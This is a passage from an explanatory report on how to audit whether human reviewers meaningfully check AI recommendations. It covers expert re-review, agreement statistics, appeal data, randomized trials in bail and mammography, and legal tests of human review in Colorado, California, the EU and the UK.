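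Lawyers use the same method to calculate recall, the share of relevant documents that a search found. *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, requires a sample of 300 documents from the relevant pile and enough from the rejected pile to bring the margin of error within 3 points, up to 2,500. Webber found that drawing about 20 percent of the sample from the relevant pile and 80 percent from the rejected pile worked reasonably well across a range of searches. For the insurer, that split would give about the same precision as 300 and 600.

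Both courts regard recall of 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate search, but neither treats the number as decisive. They also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the other side already has. An auditor should likewise consider how serious the ten missed errors are, because ten small mistakes in repair bills would be much less worrying than one wrongly refused claim for a destroyed house.

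The sample of overrides also lets an expert tell the careful reviewers from the others after reading a few of each person's overrides. If the sample includes 15 overrides from each reviewer, typically 27 of the 45 from the three careful reviewers would be justified, compared with 7 of the 255 from the other seventeen.

### When experts disagree

Now suppose the expert finds all ten missed errors but also wrongly objects to 1 percent of the correct approvals. The auditor would count about six false alarms as missed errors, bringing the total from ten to 16 and lowering the estimated catch rate from 17 to 12 percent. Because real errors are rare, even a very good expert's few mistakes can distort the result.

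A second blind expert should therefore review every case the first one objects to, mixed with some of the others so that the second expert can't tell which cases drew an objection. This removes many false alarms but won't find most of the errors the first expert overlooked. The auditor can check whether the first expert overlooks errors by planting a few in the re-review.

Experts sometimes disagree with their colleagues and with their own earlier judgments. Brady describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with 26 percent of the reports written by colleagues and 32 percent of their own. Another study found major disagreement between two readers in 5 to 9 percent of emergency X-ray cases. If claims experts disagreed that often, their disagreements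 would outnumber the AI's errors by more than two to one.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two experts give the same answer, but it is misleading when nearly every case is fine. Imagine that two experts each re-review the insurer's 600 approvals. Each objects to ten, and they have five of those in common. They agree on 590 of the 600 cases, or 98.3 percent. Two experts who each picked ten cases at random would agree on 96.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

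κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.983 − 0.967) / (1 − 0.967), or about 0.49. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these experts agree only moderately, despite their raw agreement of 98 percent.

The experts' disagreement has a large effect on the estimate. If both experts must identify an error for it to count as missed, the sample contains five missed errors and the catch rate is 30 percent. If one expert's objection is enough, the sample contains fifteen and the catch rate is 12 percent. That range is nearly as wide as the one from sampling error, and re-reviewing more claims won't narrow it.

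Sometimes the experts can settle their disagreement through discussion, or a third expert can decide. But some cases have no agreed right answer. Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" to "error" for many disagreements between radiologists, since conscientious people can read the same scan differently. He gives a common definition of an error as an interpretation that differs substantially from a consensus of peers. This suggests dividing AI recommendations into those that all the experts would accept, those they disagree about, and those that none would defend. Only the last group counts as wrong when calculating the catch rate. The auditor should also report the size of the disputed group, because a reviewer who approves a disputed recommendation hasn't clearly failed.

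Disagreement between experts is also a useful baseline. If an expert disagrees with the reviewers on 6 percent of claims and with another expert on 6 percent, the re-review gives no evidence that the reviewers are worse than the experts. The disagreement may mean that the insurer's policy wording is too vague to apply consistently.

### Why appeals are a skewed sample

Appeals give some decisions a second review, but they are an imperfect substitute for re-reviewing a sample. The people who appeal are not chosen at random, and whoever hears the appeal usually knows what the first decision was.

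The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare coverage. These plans often require approval before an expensive treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed. The figures cover all requests, whether or not AI was involved.

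The overturned denials are 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3 percent, of all denials, so the appeals don't show that four denials in five were mistakes. The share of denials that were wrong would be 9.3 percent if every unappealed denial was correct, and 97.8 percent if every unappealed denial was a mistake. Even the lower figure isn't a firm minimum, because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The first decision would then have been reasonable on the evidence available.

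The reversal rate on appeal can be high simply because wrongly refused claimants are more likely to appeal. Suppose the invented insurer refuses 4,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly. If 30 percent of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and only 1 percent of the others do, the insurer receives 90 justified appeals and 37 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 71 percent of the appealed refusals, even though 92.5 percent of all its refusals were right. Appeals also wouldn't reveal the claims it had wrongly paid, because claimants have no reason to appeal those decisions.

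Reversal rates vary widely in the newest figures. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and overturned 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The overturn rate ranged from 40 percent at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90 percent at Centene. The 67 percent average is weighted by enrolment and leaves out smaller insurers, so the drop from 80.7 percent doesn't show that anything changed. In Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, the overturn rate was 47 percent. One possible reason for the gap is that an independent reviewer automatically examines any denial a Medicare Advantage plan upholds on appeal, which gives the plan an incentive to look closely at the appeal itself.

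Reversal rates also differ by type of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report from the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for nursing-facility care at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of denials, and the insurers overturned 95 percent of those. A companion report found reversal rates of 36 percent for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association.

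The inspector general concluded that some patients had been denied care they needed, and raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. That seems right. A 95 percent reversal rate is good evidence of a problem and a good reason to investigate, but we can't tell from it how many of the other denials were mistakes. To find that out, an auditor would have to re-review a random sample of the denials nobody appealed.

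### Whether the reviewer adds anything

A reviewer changes the outcome only by overriding the AI, so the sample of overrides is enough to compare the reviewed decisions with what the AI would have done alone. The expert found that 34 of the 300 sampled overrides corrected an error and 266 overturned a correct recommendation. Scaled up to all overrides, reviewers removed 136 errors and added 1,064. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, review did more harm than good, and the difference is too large for sampling error to plausibly reverse that conclusion.

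But this doesn't show how the reviewers would have decided without the AI. They may be poor judges of claims, or good judges who stop thinking once they see a recommendation. To investigate this, the insurer could randomly select 2,000 claims a quarter, or 100 per reviewer, and hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has entered a decision. If reviewers disagreed with the AI on 12 percent of those claims but on only 3 percent of the rest, seeing the recommendation would have raised agreement by 9 percentage points. The insurer could calculate this figure from the log alone, but would have to re-review claims to find out whether the extra agreement improved the decisions. Reviewers would also notice that the recommendation was missing, and might take more care.

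### A trial of risk scores in bail hearings

Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a trial like this in Dane County, Wisconsin. Shortly after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss court or commit a new crime, and the county's system turns the tool's scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge would see the recommendation.

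Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge would have agreed with the tool in about 70 percent of cases without seeing its recommendation, so showing it raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. An ordinary log would contain only the last column, and someone reading it might conclude that the judge was following the tool three quarters of the time.

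Measuring whether the decisions improved was harder. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, the researchers couldn't calculate the judge's error rate in either half of the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that they could calculate the difference between the two rates.

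The method relies on random assignment, which makes the share of people who would offend if released about the same in both halves. If the judge releases fewer of them in one half, the judge must have set bail for more of them. In an invented example, each half has 1,000 cases. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 130 commit a new crime and 570 don't. With it, the judge releases 650 people, of whom 110 commit a new crime and 540 don't. Showing the judge the recommendation has therefore led to 20 fewer mistaken releases and 30 more unnecessary bail decisions, a net increase of ten errors. We can calculate this difference without knowing how many people in either half received bail unnecessarily.

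This works only if the recommendation affects people's behaviour solely through the judge's decision, and if seeing it in one case doesn't influence the judge in later cases. The second condition could easily fail at the insurer, where reviewers might learn what the AI tends to recommend from the claims where they see its output.

The trial found that the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by recommending cash bail for more people who didn't need it. No hearing used the tool alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower bounds for that comparison. They describe the interim results as an illustration of the method.

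The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations, but 28 percent of people committed a new crime when the judge had the recommendation, compared with 27 percent when the judge didn't. The researchers suspect that the tool predicted risk poorly in Dane County. They also estimate that the type of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 percent of people. If that estimate is right, even perfect decisions could have changed the outcomes very little, and an auditor who judged reviewers by outcomes alone might wrongly conclude that their work made no difference.

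In *Man and machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre (2026) likewise concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### AI-supported mammograms

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. They then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. Interval cancers show what the screening missed, so the researchers could calculate a catch rate without re-reading every mammogram.

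Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual method. Both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent less reading to do.

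This is strong evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to check. The trial therefore changed both the number of readers and the information they had. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, and none in which radiologists worked under the new system without the marks.

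Very different reviewers can achieve the same overall result when working with software. For example, two clinics might each detect 80 of 100 cancers. At the first, the software marks 80 and the radiologist accepts every mark but finds nothing else. At the second, the software marks 60 and the radiologist finds half of the remaining 40. If a faulty update then causes the software to mark only 50 cancers at each clinic, the first clinic's detection rate falls to 50 percent. The second clinic still detects 75 percent if its radiologist keeps finding half of the unmarked cancers. The clinics' overall results before the update would not have shown that the second radiologist was a much better safeguard against a software failure.

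Recording the two judgements separately lets researchers tell these clinics apart. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case went to a joint discussion if the AI's risk score was high enough, even when neither radiologist had flagged it. With records like these, researchers can count the cancers flagged only by the radiologists, only by the AI, and by both.

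## What laws and courts accept as proof of human review

Planted errors and re-reviews can measure how many of an AI's mistakes reviewers catch. Legal tests mostly depend instead on whether a person with the authority to disagree looked at the evidence and made up their own mind. The EDPS definition is stricter than most of these tests because it requires oversight to improve decisions.

In Colorado, California, the EU and the UK, an organisation that shows a person genuinely made a decision can avoid some of the rules for automated decisions. This gives organisations a strong incentive to show human review, so regulators have good reason to distrust evidence that takes almost no effort to produce, such as a mandatory sign-off.

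### Colorado's definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains one of the most detailed definitions of human review in any statute. The bill became law in May 2026 and replaced the state's 2024 AI act, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas such as hiring, housing, lending, insurance and public benefits.

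Under the statute, "meaningful human review" is review by someone whom the organisation has designated and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That person must also meet four conditions:

- They consider relevant primary evidence that is available.
- They have training in how to conduct the review.
- They do "not default to the system output".
- They have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of input behind it and the main factors that produced it.

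The third condition is the hardest to prove. The statute doesn't define "default", and a reviewer who agrees with the AI every time may be defaulting to it or may have checked every case and found it right.

The statute gives people a right to ask for this review only after a decision goes against them, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Many people probably won't ask. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of denials in 2024. An auditor who samples Colorado's meaningful human reviews will therefore see only the cases of people who asked for one, which may be quite unlike the rest.

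Organisations must keep the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a decision. The statute's examples are software version numbers, change logs and documentation of changes made to reduce harm, none of which concerns the reviewer. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed with the state in October 2026, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what human reviewers considered. Those records would be much more useful to an auditor than version numbers.

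The invented insurer might not have to prove any of this. The statute covers insurance claims, but it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on unfair discrimination by algorithms. It also exempts most decisions by health insurers and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. So a system like Cigna's PxDx would probably fall outside the new standard.

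### When a reviewer has seen the score

For most employers and lenders, human review matters at an earlier stage, because it can determine whether the statute applies to their AI at all. The main duties apply only if the AI "materially influences" a decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

The Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make it much easier to establish that an AI materially influenced a decision. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If an AI produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. A recruiter who merely looks at an applicant's score triggers the presumption.

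The organisation can rebut it with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, the evidence the rules list includes the following:

- The decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had the relevant expertise.
- The organisation made a decision that was inconsistent with the AI's output.

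In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on the AI's ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut the presumption.

The presumption matters most when the records are uninformative. A mandatory sign-off has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it supports neither side. An employer with nothing but sign-offs might win if the state had to prove that a score influenced a decision, but loses under the presumption. Employers who want to stay outside the law's scope therefore have a reason to keep better records, which is probably the rule's most valuable effect.

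### How much the rebuttal evidence proves

If the invented insurer had to rebut the presumption, it could easily show several of the listed items, even for its seventeen careless reviewers. Each reviewer had authority to override the AI and around 14 minutes per claim, which is plenty of time, although 60 percent of reviews lasted under 40 seconds. A rule about the time available to a reviewer is weaker than one about the time spent, and an auditor should check both.

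Each reviewer could also point to 60 decisions in which they overrode the AI's recommendation. Each override is good evidence that the AI did not dictate that decision, but weak evidence about the other 1,940, because the number of overrides doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful or was overriding at random.

That leaves independent review of other information, which the careless reviewers would struggle with. They opened the file for only 40 percent of their claims, so the log of opened files would help the insurer in some cases and hurt it in others.

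Even good evidence of independent review doesn't establish that the score had no influence. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge had other information and full authority to disagree, but still agreed with the recommendation more often when shown it. Collecting the evidence on Colorado's list costs less than running such a trial, but that evidence mostly shows that the reviewer could have disagreed with the AI.

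If an applicant disputes a decision, the organisation needs the evidence for that specific decision, and good average results from an audit sample can't replace a missing record.

### The later review

Staney lists the deadlines that the rules set when an AI has materially influenced an adverse decision. The organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the AI's role in it. If the person asks for a human review, the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45 days. A log can prove that the organisation met these deadlines, and a computer can check all of them.

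The rules also specify that AI "may not assist" in this review, which should reduce the risk that the second reviewer repeats the AI's mistake. Compliance is difficult to audit, because a reviewer can paste a case into a chatbot on another device without leaving a trace in the organisation's log. The quoted wording also does not guarantee a blind re-review.

### Objections to the rules

Business groups objected mainly to the timetable and the reach of the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded to an October draft on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. The state had offered only a statement that it would concentrate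 on "egregious and intentional violations", and he pointed out that this statement isn't binding. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups also raised the timetable at a public hearing, along with possible conflicts with existing laws.

The complaint about time is reasonable. An employer that has never recorded how its recruiters reach decisions can't create those records for past decisions, and six weeks is a short time to design a good system. Some employers will probably add another mandatory box to tick, which would be nearly useless.

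Crenshaw also argued that the state should narrow the presumption to match the statute. The presumption is broader, because it applies as soon as someone has seen an output, while the statute requires the output to affect the outcome. But the statute expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions about material influence. An organisation also usually knows far more than the state about how its staff reached a decision, so placing the burden on the organisation seems fair, provided that ordinary careful reviewers can meet it.

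There was disagreement over how easily they could meet it. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog about data privacy, explained that the first draft, from August, offered two versions of the test, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption was to rebut. On the other side of the debate, the advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

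The adopted rules are broader than the August draft in one respect. The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, left loan servicing and debt collection out of its definition of financial services. The adopted version expressly includes them, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

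### The hold on enforcement

Colorado can't yet enforce any of this. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 act, and the US government joined the case on its side. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), a federal magistrate judge's ruling of 27 April, granted a pause that both xAI and the Attorney General had requested. The pause also covers any law passed in the same legislative session to replace the 2024 act, which includes Senate Bill 26-189.

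The order bars the Attorney General from starting an investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has to file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules. If 19 November counts as final adoption, the deadline is 17 December 2026. Staney, writing on 3 December, describes the rules as adopted but not yet final, so the deadline may be later.

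Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that violations during the pause are protected from penalties and investigation, even after it ends. The duties still begin on 1 January 2027, but an employer that ignores them in the first weeks may face no consequences from the state.

Enforcement will be fairly lenient even after the pause. Only the Attorney General can enforce the statute, which gives individuals no new right to sue. If the Attorney General thinks an organisation can fix a violation, the organisation gets 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. It can use that time to correct its procedures, though this won't recover evidence it never recorded.

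### California's three-part test

California's rules for automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, and start from nearly the opposite position. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy profession's main association, explains that they apply only when an AI "substantially replaces" human decision-making. That means the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must do three things:

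- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

California and Colorado differ in how they treat a recruiter who understands the AI's score, reads the whole application and is free to reject the AI's advice. In California, the recruiter's involvement takes the AI outside the rules. In Colorado, the rules apply to the employer by default because the recruiter has seen the score, and the employer has to produce evidence to be exempt.

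A sign-off can't show that the recruiter knew how to interpret the score. Training records help a little, though a better test is to show the recruiter some scores and ask what they mean.

California's rules also reach fewer organisations. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's list of decisions omits insurance, which Colorado covers.

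### Token involvement under EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If "solely" is read literally, an organisation could avoid this restriction by having someone click "approve".

In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the AI's output without any influence on the result, the regulators still regard the decision as solely automated. They also expect organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. That record describes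 the intended process, so an auditor still has to find out whether staff follow it.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea to Uber on 4 April 2023. Drivers had sued after Uber deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged cases, and that two members of a specialist team had to agree before it deactivated a driver. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had made the decisions remotely, from an office in Kraków, without giving the drivers a chance to be heard.

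The court wanted to know what the two people named for each Uber deactivation had contributed. An audit of Uber's records might have found both names every time and reported no deviations without checking this. The American judge in the Cigna case took a similar view of medical directors who only push a button, though that case was at a much earlier stage.

The EU's highest court went further in *SCHUFA Holding*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't prove that a person made the decision, since it may have been made when the score was produced.

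A log can provide evidence that lenders nearly always follow the score, which is relevant to this test, although lenders may also reach the same answer independently.

### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats logging and oversight as separate duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes interpreting the output, overriding it and staying aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

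A complete log can therefore satisfy Article 12 without proving anything about the human overseers Article 26 requires. The Act's logging rules generally don't require the log to name a reviewer, except for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. There, at least two competent people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. Two names are better evidence than one, but Uber's case shows why an auditor should check more than the names.

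The Act requires organisations to keep these logs for at least six months, while Colorado requires three years for its records. An auditor who arrives after eight months may find that the organisation has lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law requires it to keep them longer.

These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The invented insurer's system might not be covered in any case, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in insurance includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies but doesn't mention property damage claims.

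### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Its new provisions, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The government can add detail through regulations.

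The Act also lets organisations make more decisions without a person. The old law generally prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The Act permits most of them with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those involving sensitive data such as health information. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. Because organisations can now lawfully leave more AI decisions unreviewed, they have somewhat less reason to pretend that a person reviews them, though they may still claim human involvement to avoid the safeguards.

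The ICO advises organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output, and why. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it.

The "mystery shopping" in the ICO's audit toolkit is a more direct test. The toolkit isn't binding, and a court could find human review inadequate even if it passes the toolkit's tests.

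### What a log could show for each element

The legal tests share many of the same elements, though no single law includes all of them.

| Element | Where it appears | What a log could show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | Colorado, California, EU guidelines, AI Act | The reviewer's role and formal powers | Interviews and internal targets, to find out whether managers discourage overrides |
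| Review of evidence beyond the output | Colorado, California, EU guidelines | Files opened, and reviews too short for reading | Questions about the file, or notes with facts from it |
| Training or competence | Colorado, California, EU guidelines, AI Act | Dates of training, if linked to staff records | Planted errors or blind re-review |
| Enough time | Colorado's rebuttal evidence | Time per case and cases per day | A defensible minimum for that kind of case |
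| Not defaulting to the output | Colorado | The override rate, which is ambiguous | Planted errors, or a trial that hides some outputs |
| Understanding the AI's limits | Colorado, AI Act | Which guidance the screen displayed | Questions to reviewers about known weaknesses |
| No AI help in the later review | Colorado | AI tools used inside the logged system | Interviews and checks on other software |
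| Meeting deadlines | Colorado | Dates of requests, replies and decisions | Usually none, if the clocks are reliable |

A log can fully establish only the last of these. For most of the others it is better at disproving compliance than proving it.

### The proof drill

A supervisor could also test these elements by asking a firm to reconstruct a single decision, a proposal known as the "proof drill". The firm has to show what the AI recommended, which version produced it, what evidence the reviewer had, who decided and why. This suits legal disputes well because a court or regulator often has to judge one person's case rather than an average.

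The drill mainly tests whether the firm can trace its decisions. It will quickly expose a firm that overwrites old case files, can't tell which version of the AI was running, or doesn't know who used a shared login. Such a firm would find it very hard to rebut Colorado's presumption.

One case is a very small sample, however. If the supervisor picks a case at random and the firm reconstructs it perfectly, then at 95 percent confidence up to 95 percent of the firm's cases could still be impossible to reconstruct. A failure is modestly more informative, since by the same reasoning at least 5 percent of cases probably have the problem. The supervisor must also choose the case, because the firm would pick a good one. A firm with weeks to prepare can also assemble an explanation that nobody had in mind when they made the decision.

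A successful reconstruction doesn't prove careful review either. The invented insurer could produce the recommendation, the claim file, the reviewer's name and the decision for any of its 40,000 claims, including the 664 in which the reviewer missed an error. Re-reviewing one random claim would probably not reveal the problem, because about 96 percent of the final decisions were right.

Adding the review time makes the drill much stronger. About 60 percent of the insurer's reviews lasted less than 40 seconds, so a single random case would probably include a review too short for reading even the essential documents. Five random cases would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one. The supervisor could then ask the reviewer, without warning and before they reopen the file, what they normally check in that kind of claim, and compare the answer with the log of what they opened.
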